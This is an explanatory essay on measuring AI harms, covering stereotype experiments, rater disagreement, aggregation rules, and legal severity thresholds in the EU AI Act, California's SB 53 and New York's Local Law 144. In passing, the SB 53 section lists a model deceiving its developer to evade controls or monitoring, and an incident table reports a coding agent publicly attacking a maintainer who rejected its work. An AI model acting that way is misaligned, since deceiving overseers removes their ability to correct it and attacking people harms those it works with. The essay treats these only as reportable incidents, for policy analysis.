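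Wallach and colleagues treat the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. A developer could reduce the dish count to zero by never suggesting Ethiopian food, even to people who would like it. In Wallach and colleagues' own example, a developer who suppresses demeaning text may also block answers to people who want help writing about their experience of abuse or prejudice.

Separating the definition from the instrument helps with negotiation, because affected people can argue about what counts as demeaning without reading any code.

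### What people feel and what they do

Whether an audit finds any harm can depend on which indicator it uses. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured two kinds of harm from the same errors. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is a self-reported negative experience.

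The errors came from software that recognises objects in photos. Wrongly detecting an oven in a picture of a woman reinforces a stereotype, while the same error in a picture of a man violates it. Wrongly detecting a bowl is neutral.

Wang and colleagues first asked 80 people which of 80 common objects Americans associate with men or women. For just 13 of the objects, more than half of the people asked reported a stereotype, such as one linking handbags with women. Nobody reported one for 18 objects, including keyboards, which earlier researchers had treated as stereotypically linked with men. Those researchers' scores had a problem with construct validity because they counted errors that the public did not recognise as stereotypes.

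The same participants explained their answers, and people who agreed that something was a stereotype often disagreed about why. Some linked cats with women because of the phrase "cat lady", and others because they thought women prefer cats to dogs. When asked which gender a stereotype harmed, women named women 79% of the time, and men named women 67% of the time.

To look for pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues showed 600 people a page of photo search results. The errors each person saw were all reinforcing, all violating or all neutral. In the oven version, five of the eight photos contained an oven and three were errors. Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, how competent and warm women are, and how they felt about women. They also tagged and captioned new photos, a task that online workers often do to create training data for AI. After correcting for the number of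 comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

In an experiment measuring experiential harm, 100 people each rated every type of error from 0 (not at all personally harmful) to 9 (extremely).

| Difference in average rating | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing minus neutral | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcing minus violating | 0.28 | 0.73 | −0.16 |

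Chance could explain both of the men's results and the 0.28 for everyone, but not the women's results.

In a larger experiment, 300 people reported feelings such as shame and distress in response to errors involving 60 objects. Women again rated reinforcing errors as worse than violating ones, by 0.25. Men rated violating errors as worse, by 0.34, and were especially bothered when the software detected things like lipstick on a man. The two effects cancelled out, so an auditor who reported only the overall average would have concluded that it makes no difference whether the software wrongly detects a skirt on a woman or a man.

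#### What each view would conclude

Someone whose fixed definition of harm requires a change in beliefs or behaviour would conclude that the experiments found none. But participants saw the errors only briefly, so this isn't strong evidence that the errors are harmless. Wang and colleagues suspect that such changes are too slow and diffuse for a short experiment to detect.

Under a fixed definition based on reported distress, the same person would find that the oven harms women and the lipstick harms men. This evidence has a different weakness, because participants rated errors at a researcher's request and might have felt less distress if they had come across one in their own photos.

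Someone who favours negotiation would say that the women's reports should count even without any effect on behaviour. But then it is hard to ignore the men's reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that the men's reaction may come from threatened masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give it less weight if so, but they did not test this explanation. An auditor who discounts a report because of the attitude behind it also needs a standard other than the reports themselves. This is a serious problem for the view that harm is whatever people report. It is less serious for negotiation, because other participants can ask the men for their reasons and judge whether those reasons are good.

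### How much groups differ

In several recent datasets, many people from different groups judge the same outputs. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images on a five-point scale. Each image was judged by raters from at least 20 of the groups. The table shows how often the first of two randomly chosen people gives the higher score, where 0.5 means no difference.

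| Pair | How harmful do you find this? | How harmful would others find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| A Black and a White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A rater aged 18–27 and one aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These gaps are small, and they shrink when people guess at others' reactions. An auditor who wants to know whether groups experience an output differently should therefore ask raters about their own reactions.

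People within a group also disagreed a lot. Overall agreement was only 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Young Black raters, the most cohesive group, agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with outsiders was close to 0.24, their agreement among themselves was only about 0.34. However, the researchers favoured images that trained raters had disagreed about, so people would probably agree more about ordinary outputs.

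Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets, including this one, in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Some raters are consistently stricter than others. Age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5% of this variation in strictness on average, and so did raters' cultural region. Nearly all of the variation was therefore between raters in the same demographic or regional groups.

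Groups can still differ sharply over particular outputs. Saakyan and colleagues also divided countries into four cultural groups, according to how traditional or secular their values are and how much they emphasise survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets, roughly one output in ten was probably unsafe according to exactly one group. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries marked a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church as offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

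The one-in-ten figure depends on a lenient test. Saakyan and colleagues generally counted any score above the lowest as "unsafe" and only required the disagreement between groups to be more likely than not. When they required a probability of 70%, the share fell to about 3%. An auditor who looks only at average differences between groups could still miss most of these cases.

#### The same scale in different hands

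Some apparent disagreements about harm arise because raters use the scale differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four raters ranked categories of harm almost identically, but their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. Each rater gave the highest scores to harms close to their own experience of disability. If an auditor counts every score of 3 or more as harmful, two raters who agree about which outputs are worse can give opposite verdicts.

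In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a group's higher scores went with more serious violations, and found that the answer depended on who judged seriousness. On the images from *Whose View of Safety?*, Black raters' scores were the poorest match for the judgement of the rest of the crowd. When trained raters with written guidelines set the standard instead, the poorest matches were Latino and East Asian raters' scores. An auditor who removed raters as "unreliable" for disagreeing with the crowd would have removed many Black raters, even though their scores matched the trained raters' judgement better than some other groups' did.

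Using AI models in place of the missing raters would be cheaper. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four small models, which did not reliably predict the cultural groups' judgements, though larger models might do better. The small models were more useful for identifying outputs that the groups were likely to disagree about, which an auditor could then send to human raters.

### Combining a hundred ratings

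In an invented example, an auditor shows one of the chatbot's answers to 100 raters, 20 of whom belong to group A, which the answer describes. In group A, 14 raters (70%) call the answer harmful, while 8 of the other 80 raters (10%) do.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of all raters must object | 22% object | Passes |
| The average of the two groups' rates must exceed 50% | 40% | Passes |
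| A majority of any one group is enough | 70% of group A object | Flagged |
| One objection is enough | 22 people object | Flagged |
| Report the whole distribution | 14 of 20 and 8 of 80 object | None |

Under majority vote, even if all 20 members of group A object to an answer, it is flagged only if at least 31 others also object.

One remedy is to give some people's ratings more weight. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) proposes a weighted average in which the people a message targets can count for more. If group A gets a share w of the total weight, the score is

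0.7w + 0.1(1 − w)

This exceeds 50% only if w is more than two-thirds, so the 20 members of group A would together need more than twice the combined weight of the other 80 people. The auditor can calculate the result each weight gives, but choosing a weight is a value judgement.

A representative panel doesn't solve the problem, because a small group still makes up only a small part of the panel. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated moderation teams using 16,221 Americans' judgements of online comments. They measured how much each team's removals reduced the toxicity that different groups saw in the remaining comments. When teams matched the US population, Black people and lesbian, gay and bisexual people benefited least. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people caught up with everyone else only when they made up more than about 40% of the team.

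Removing a comment whenever one of five people objected widened the gap between lesbian, gay and bisexual people and everyone else from 4–6 percentage points with a single moderator to 8–16 points. This is partly because the rule removes more comments in total. The rule also gives power to whoever objects most readily, and that person may not belong to the group the comment is about. Chen and Lee had to estimate many of the judgements for this test because most people had rated only a few comments.

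#### The members of group A who disagree

Six members of group A saw no harm in the answer, and the woman who was pleased with her list of stews would be one of them. A rule that follows the group's majority overrules these six, just as a majority vote of all raters overrules the 14 members who did see harm.

The auditor could divide group A further. Suppose eight of its raters are over 60 and only three of them object, while 11 of the 12 younger ones do. The answer is then harmful according to group A as a whole and its younger members, but not its older ones. She could keep dividing until each group contained one person, which might suit a personalised system but would not give her a single verdict on the answer.

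Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 30 groups of five raters, and each rater has a 10% chance of mistakenly calling a harmless answer harmful. A majority of any particular group will do so less than 1% of the time. But for about 23% of harmless answers, a majority of at least one group will, and the answer would be flagged. With 20 raters in each group, false alarms would almost never happen.

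Saakyan and colleagues' rule takes group size into account. If k of a group's n raters call an output unsafe, they estimate the probability that most people in the wider group would agree:

H = P(θ > 0.5), where θ follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution

θ is the unknown share of the wider group who would call the output unsafe. The formula starts with every share equally likely and updates this using the ratings. The paper multiplies one group's H by (1 − H) for each of the other groups to find outputs that only that group considers unsafe.

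For the answer about group A, this gives 0.96. If the auditor had asked only 15 people, and two of the three in group A and one of the other 12 had objected, it would give 0.69. The answer would then be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, although similar percentages of people objected in both cases.

A rule that favours the affected group should also let it clear an output that others have flagged. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content about Asian people. If groups can only add flags, a chatbot may avoid topics that the people concerned are happy to discuss.

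#### Reporting the whole distribution

Reporting that 14 of 20 and 8 of 80 people objected lets readers apply a different rule. But if the auditor gives no verdict, the developer, who has an interest in a lenient rule, will often decide whether the chatbot should keep giving the answer. It seems best to publish both the distribution and a verdict, based on a rule that the auditor and the affected people chose before seeing any ratings.

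Discarding the outputs that people disagree about is a worse solution, because those outputs can be harmful more often than the others. In *DisaBench*, two raters agreed on 382 of 525 chatbot answers and judged 17.5% of those 382 harmful. A third rater settled the 143 disputed answers and judged 57 of them (40%) harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

### Telling errors from differences in values

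Some of the six dissenters may simply have misread the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why raters disagree. Each needs a different response:

- If raters misunderstood the task or carried it out carelessly, the auditor should train them better or check their work.
- If the instructions were ambiguous, she should rewrite them.
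- If people have different values, she should discuss with them how to take those differences into account.

Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. They trained a simple model to predict each person's ratings from features of the conversation, such as "the chatbot changes the subject", then compared its rules with those of a model trained on experts' ratings. Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot responded safely. This was an error, because the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user. Oesterling and colleagues call this ambiguity, because the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject was acceptable.

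In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Most raters in their late twenties to early forties called the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a difference in values, although the disagreement is also about whether changing the subject is enough. They acknowledge that differences in values are hard to separate from unclear instructions, because clarifying an instruction often means choosing between people's values.

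#### Checks an auditor can make

An auditor can show people some outputs twice without telling them. If someone's verdicts change at random, carelessness is a likely explanation. The auditor can also correct the instructions or supply a missing fact, then ask again. A teacher who sees nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle may change her mind after learning about Hawai'i's plantations. If she knows the history and still sees no harm, her disagreement is probably about values.

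Another method is to ask raters which words they based their verdict on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used this method to study disagreements about whether posts were hateful or merely offensive. It measured overlap as the number of words both raters highlighted, divided by the number either highlighted. Most pairs who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words, and some exactly the same ones. This is good evidence that they had not misread the post, but weaker evidence that their values differed, since they might have understood the word "hateful" differently.

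One disagreement can also lead to another, and *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, has a separate category for disagreements that arise this way. For example, two people who disagree about whom a comment insults will probably also disagree about whom it harms. The auditor should then look into the first disagreement and not count the second as further evidence that their values differ.

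She needs to check the people who called an output harmful as carefully as those who didn't. Suppose two of the six dissenters in group A had judged the user's question instead of the chatbot's answer, and now say the answer is harmful. If she checks only the dissenters, the count rises from 14 to 16 of 20. But if three of the original 14 made the same mistake and now see no harm, the correct count is 13.

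A rater who disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily wrong. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health advice from AI, found that experts' disagreements with each other reflected different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings cannot reconcile. In the conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied, the experts considered it safe for the chatbot to change the subject. Some raters objected, and the researchers thought they had a point, because a chatbot that says nothing about a harmful claim can seem to accept it.

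## Setting the level at which harm requires action

An auditor who has scored a system's outputs still has to decide whether the results require anyone to act. Laws usually settle this with a severity threshold, the level of harm that triggers a report or some other required action.

### Why laws use fixed thresholds

If a law required AI companies to report any harm that the affected people consider serious, a company could not know whether it had to report a harm until it had asked them. A regulator that wanted to fine the company would have to defend those people's answer in court, and a company with good lawyers could dispute every case. A requirement to report every death within ten days would leave much less to dispute.

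Thresholds also keep regulators from receiving reports that call for no action. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives this as a reason for limiting reports to serious incidents.

The case for a high threshold is weaker when the aim is to learn from mistakes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. A regulator who wants to learn also needs reports of near misses and small failures, which a high threshold excludes.

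### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, it is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- a death, or "serious harm to a person's health"
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights"
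- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. A company must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or an infringement that spans several EU countries (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*).

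This duty has little practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the definition but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, but that article seems to apply to nobody until some systems count as high-risk. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the rules start, so the invented benefits office could run its screener for years before anyone had to report an incident.

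Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and commentators disagree about which incidents it covers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

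#### What "serious" means

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. The Commission's draft guidance, written for high-risk systems, fills some of the gaps:

- A psychological disease is serious if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.
- Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.
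- A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. One example is a hiring system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

The European Commission inferred the limit to large-scale breaches from the word "serious" in "serious incident", since the Act does not state it. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. So even with a fixed definition, officials and consultation respondents are still working out part of it.

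The guidance also uses a counterfactual test, under which an incident causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the incident. The phrase "in its concrete form" helps with preemption, where something else would have caused harm anyway. For example, Bobby Knight's choking of Phil caused the injury to Phil's throat, even though Phil would otherwise have suffered something worse.

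### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes "arising from a single incident":

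- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

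1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

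The 50-person figure often used to summarise the law applies only to catastrophic risks. The law also covers a developer's loss of control of a model if at least one person is injured, and deception even if no one is.

Legislators chose the number of victims that sets the threshold, since nothing about the harm itself changes between the fiftieth victim and the fifty-first. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill put the line at more than 100 deaths, and a later Assembly analysis put it at more than 50. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this review does not include the casualty and damage figures.

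### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, deals with much smaller harms. An employer who uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

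If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The city requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The combined ratios would have exposed the problem with the hypothetical hiring tool that passed separate checks for sex and race.

Local Law 144 specifies how to measure the harm but sets no minimum ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.67, which falls short of the four-fifths guideline, has complied with the law, though the applicants may still have a claim under discrimination law. Publishing nothing violates Local Law 144 even if the employer's tool treats everyone alike.

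Reviews suggest that few employers publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

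In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. An exact formula does little to help applicants if the employer can decide whether to apply it and officials rarely check.

### Testing the thresholds on ten incidents

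Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules like these would detect the incidents they exist to catch. They combined ideas from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance into eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response:

1. **Causation.** Did AI contribute to the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
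2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as many do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, nobody should wait for proof of harm.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them as a group.
5. **Harm.** Which category of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
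6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The result is "escalate" if the incident meets the third criterion, or if it reaches level 4 and spreads across borders.

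Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A group linked to China used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including of minors | Escalate |
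| Researchers got into an exposed database of the AI-agent platform Moltbook and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
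| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network seeded chatbots' training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for incidents like the espionage, which had a clear start, obvious severity and an identifiable role for AI. Their exclusion of the school shooting is more troubling. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so AI might have helped prevent the attack, but it did not cause it. A framework that first requires AI to have caused the harm will exclude failures to prevent harm, however badly someone behaved.

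Gomez and colleagues both chose the test incidents and wrote the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the same cases differently. Ten incidents can reveal gaps in a rule, but not how often real incidents fall into them.

#### Stuck at level 3

Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm met the written description of level 4 in any category. The descriptions of each level suit harms that are easy to count. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity do not fit them, so both incidents scored 3 in several categories. The scale had no rule for combining scores, so an incident with five scores of 3 ranked below one with a single 4.

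Gomez and colleagues treated the fake images made with Grok as one incident because they shared a cause, and judged the whole to be at level 4 or 5. One image assessed alone might score 2 or 3, but at the peak people were making about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues treated the chatbot conversations the same way, though most would look minor individually.

It is not entirely clear how these findings fit together, since a group of incidents must also reach level 4 in some category. The assessors seem to have judged the total themselves, without a written rule for how many level 3 harms make a level 4. Adding a category for psychological harm, as MIT did for its incident tracker, would give assessors somewhere to record distress, but they would still need a way to add it up.

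The EU has since avoided the problem for deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 the amended AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems designed for this, and others that can foreseeably do it and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies without anyone having to score the severity of the harm or count the victims. The ban is a working example of a fixed definition that takes account of people's attitudes, because it depends on the consent of the person shown.

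### Four ways to miss a harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in existing rules that lead to missed harm.

A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn whether anyone used the weapon. Yet most of the AI Act's incident categories, and three of the four in SB 53, apply only once harm has occurred. By contrast, countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization immediately, whether or not it has spread.

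One criticism of harm thresholds is that they assess incidents one at a time. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", so a thousand small frauds would not together count as a catastrophe. By contrast, DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, requires firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. The criticism is less fair to the AI Act, because the draft guidance limits reportable rights breaches to those on a large scale, and judging scale requires looking at many cases together.

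A breach of fundamental rights is not a testable threshold for reporting, because a developer must first identify every relevant obligation, decide what would break each one, and find signs of this in its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage are easy to apply but exclude a wide range of lesser harms. A data breach that causes psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both. DORA offers a compromise, with several moderate thresholds such as 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000.

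Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so a rule that requires an incident date will never apply to them.

The developer is also usually the only one who can see a problem before it causes harm, and it has the least incentive to report. Gomez and colleagues treat this as a reason to make reporting mandatory. They also want severity scores to reflect who is affected, since a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous for someone with psychosis. Developers already try to detect users' ages and signs of mental illness, but existing severity scales don't include these factors.

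### Harm without an event

Gomez and colleagues call ongoing harm of this kind a standing condition. Unlike a hazard, it involves harm that is already happening. The harm is spread thinly over many people, and no single event starts or ends it. Their main example is the psychological harm linked to chatbots. OpenAI itself estimates that hundreds of thousands of users are at risk each week.

Ordinary thresholds work badly here because the harm is always present and always crosses borders. If a rule counts this harm, it would require an emergency response every day, and people would soon ignore the rule, but if it excludes the harm, it would never require any response.

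The proposed remedy is tolerance-based monitoring, in which regulators or companies track how common a harm is and act when its frequency changes abnormally or exceeds an agreed limit. The approach is modelled on financial regulation. Banks know that some fraud will occur every day, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

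These models would work differently for AI. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, 0.1% of whom become so dependent on it that they neglect their work or sleep. If regulators act only when the rate rises by a fifth, to 0.12%, a steady rate of 0.1% harms 10,000 people every week without a response. If the number of users doubles and the rate stays the same, the total rises to 20,000, still without a response. A limit on the total number of people harmed, which is closer to the Bank of England's approach, would catch this. Regulators probably need both kinds of rule, because a baseline alone can turn existing harm into the accepted standard.

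Monitoring also depends on agreed categories. Banks could compare losses only after the international Basel II rules standardised the types of event they recorded. AI developers do not yet measure the same things. OpenAI has counted users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that could disempower people. These categories overlap but are not the same. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing on categories first, then collecting data continuously, and only then setting tolerances. Otherwise each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

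### Ranking without exact numbers

Every severity scale so far requires someone to assign a level, and people often disagree about which one. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only an ordinal scale of severity.

For each type of harm in the AIAAIC Repository, Vei and colleagues measure how far the incidents cluster at particular levels of severity, using a variation on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention. They report that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added errors to the annotations. People with different views could supply their own order of severity and see whether the priorities change, which makes the method useful for negotiation.

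Vei and colleagues' measure relies more on numerical assumptions than it seems to. With purely ranked data, it rises and falls with an older measure, the Criticality Index, which averages ranks and so treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose all incidents of one type are at level 3, while another type has half at level 1 and half at level 5. Both average 3, but if level 5 means death, most people would want to deal with the second type first. The method can help a regulator decide where to look, but it can't determine which incidents a company should report.

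### What thresholds are good for

The strongest argument for fixed thresholds is that they help the less powerful party. If a benefits office and a homeless applicant have to negotiate whether refusing her was a serious harm, the office will usually win. She can cite a rule that already counts the refusal as serious. But companies can still influence a fixed rule when legislators write it, and employers in New York can avoid one by deciding that it doesn't cover them. Thresholds work best when someone other than the company decides whether they apply.

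Severity scales also work better for harms that are easy to count. Gomez and colleagues admit that such scales, including their own, cover deaths and property damage more easily than diffuse harms or those that fall mainly on marginalised groups. Negotiation can help because affected people can say which harms belong on the scale and how much of each they would tolerate. The resulting thresholds should then stay fixed until the next review.

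For the benefits screener, the office and the claimants could agree on three rules before seeing any results. The office would investigate every wrongful refusal that costs someone their home. It would suspend the system if any group's approval rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's. Claimants could demand a review of problems that neither rule covers, such as long waits. The system approves 56% of eligible applicants without a fixed address and 96% of the others. The ratio is 0.58, so the office would have to suspend the system, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall than the clerks did.

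## Repeating the audit as systems, people and standards change

The benefits office and the claimants can keep their thresholds fixed until the next review, but the developer may update the screener in the meantime. Claimants may also come to resent a question that never used to bother them, or the public may start to expect better treatment from government offices. An auditor who repeats the audit and finds more harm than last time needs to know which of these happened.

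Personalised chatbots make this harder, because they can change with every conversation. Cha argues that auditors can't keep using one fixed definition of harm for such systems. Cha's position paper reports no experiment, but other researchers have followed chatbot users over days or weeks, and their results are relevant to Cha's premises.

### Three assumptions about harm

Cha's argument concerns experiential harm, the kind that people report themselves. According to Cha, many audits make three assumptions about it:

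1. Auditors can specify harm without observing real interactions.
2. Members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way.
3. Harm does not change over time.

Cha challenges the first assumption, pointing out that auditors often send prepared questions to a chatbot that remembers nobody, whereas a personalised chatbot adapts its tone and assumptions to each user. Artificial prompts can mislead, although the ones Wang, Beeghly and colleagues used exaggerated the stereotyping. Social media companies have a related problem. As *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) explains, surveys of users detect harassment that the platforms' software misses, partly because platforms and users define harassment differently and partly because the harm can depend on how the harasser and the victim know each other.

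These are two separate objections. The first is that prepared questions produce unrealistic answers, which auditors can address by collecting answers from real use. The second is that nobody can tell from an answer whether it hurt the user, so auditors would have to ask them. Neither objection rules out a fixed definition of harm, because a definition can refer to the user's reaction.

The second assumption fails whenever people in one group disagree, as the two women with Ethiopian names do. Using smaller groups doesn't solve this, because there are soon too many combinations to test.

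Cha argues against the third by citing psychological studies in which people's circumstances and personalities affected whether they found an ambiguous remark harmful, and their knowledge of history affected whether they recognised racism. Changes in such factors could lead Cha's imagined user to start objecting to the food suggestions.

Cha exempts slurs, explicit stereotypes and overt abuse from negotiation because people broadly agree that they are harmful. The cases left to negotiate are ambiguous ones, in which the harm depends on how someone interprets the chatbot's framing or assumptions. The exemption is sensible, but what people broadly agree on changes over time, so even a list of non-negotiable harms should be dated.

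### Why Cha doubts that better personalisation would help

A chatbot could perhaps learn what each user considers harmful from her reactions, and stop offering stews to the woman who dislikes them. Cha accepts that this might work in theory but objects that it would burden some users much more than others.

Part of the burden on users is the work of correcting chatbots. Chatbots tend to default to the values of rich Western countries, so users who share those values rarely need to correct them. Other users have to do so repeatedly, and they experience the harm each time before they can object. The developer decides whether a correction has any effect, and these users usually can't tell whether it did.

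The woman may also lose some privacy. To explain why the stews bother her, she may have to tell the chatbot about her family or how her colleagues treat her. Even if she only says she dislikes the list, the chatbot may infer something about her. Someone happy with the default answers doesn't have to reveal any of this. Cha adds that many marginalised communities, especially Indigenous ones, already see data collection as extraction.

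There is good evidence that personal information can make answers safer. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, giving six leading models information about the user raised their safety scores by 43.2%. A program that chose what to ask users improved scores by up to 31.6% with an average of 2.7 questions. Answering so few questions takes little effort, but some people may not want to answer even one about debt or mental illness. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that personal information also made models bring up irrelevant details about users, narrow what they offered and agree with users too readily.

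Neither study tests Cha's main claim, that the burden falls unequally on different groups. Researchers could test it by counting how many corrections and personal details people from each group have to supply before a chatbot's answers suit them equally well. The claim seems likely to be true, but a difference of one correction or detail would make it a much weaker objection than a difference of fifty.

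### Marking harm in the conversation

Cha proposes letting users mark harm as it happens. The woman who dislikes the dinner list could press a button beside it and give a reason if she wished. The chatbot would then adjust its later answers to her, but nobody would treat her mark as proof that such lists are harmful in general.

She could also read other users' descriptions of harm, so she would not have to explain everything herself. For example, a user might write that the chatbot guessed someone's ancestry from a name. She could accept, reject or change that description, and revise her choice later. The descriptions would show where members of a group disagree, so that the majority would not set the standard for everyone else. She could also refuse personalisation altogether.

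Taking part would be voluntary. Cha insists that users should face no penalty for staying silent, and should not have to report harm or disclose a lot about themselves to be safe.

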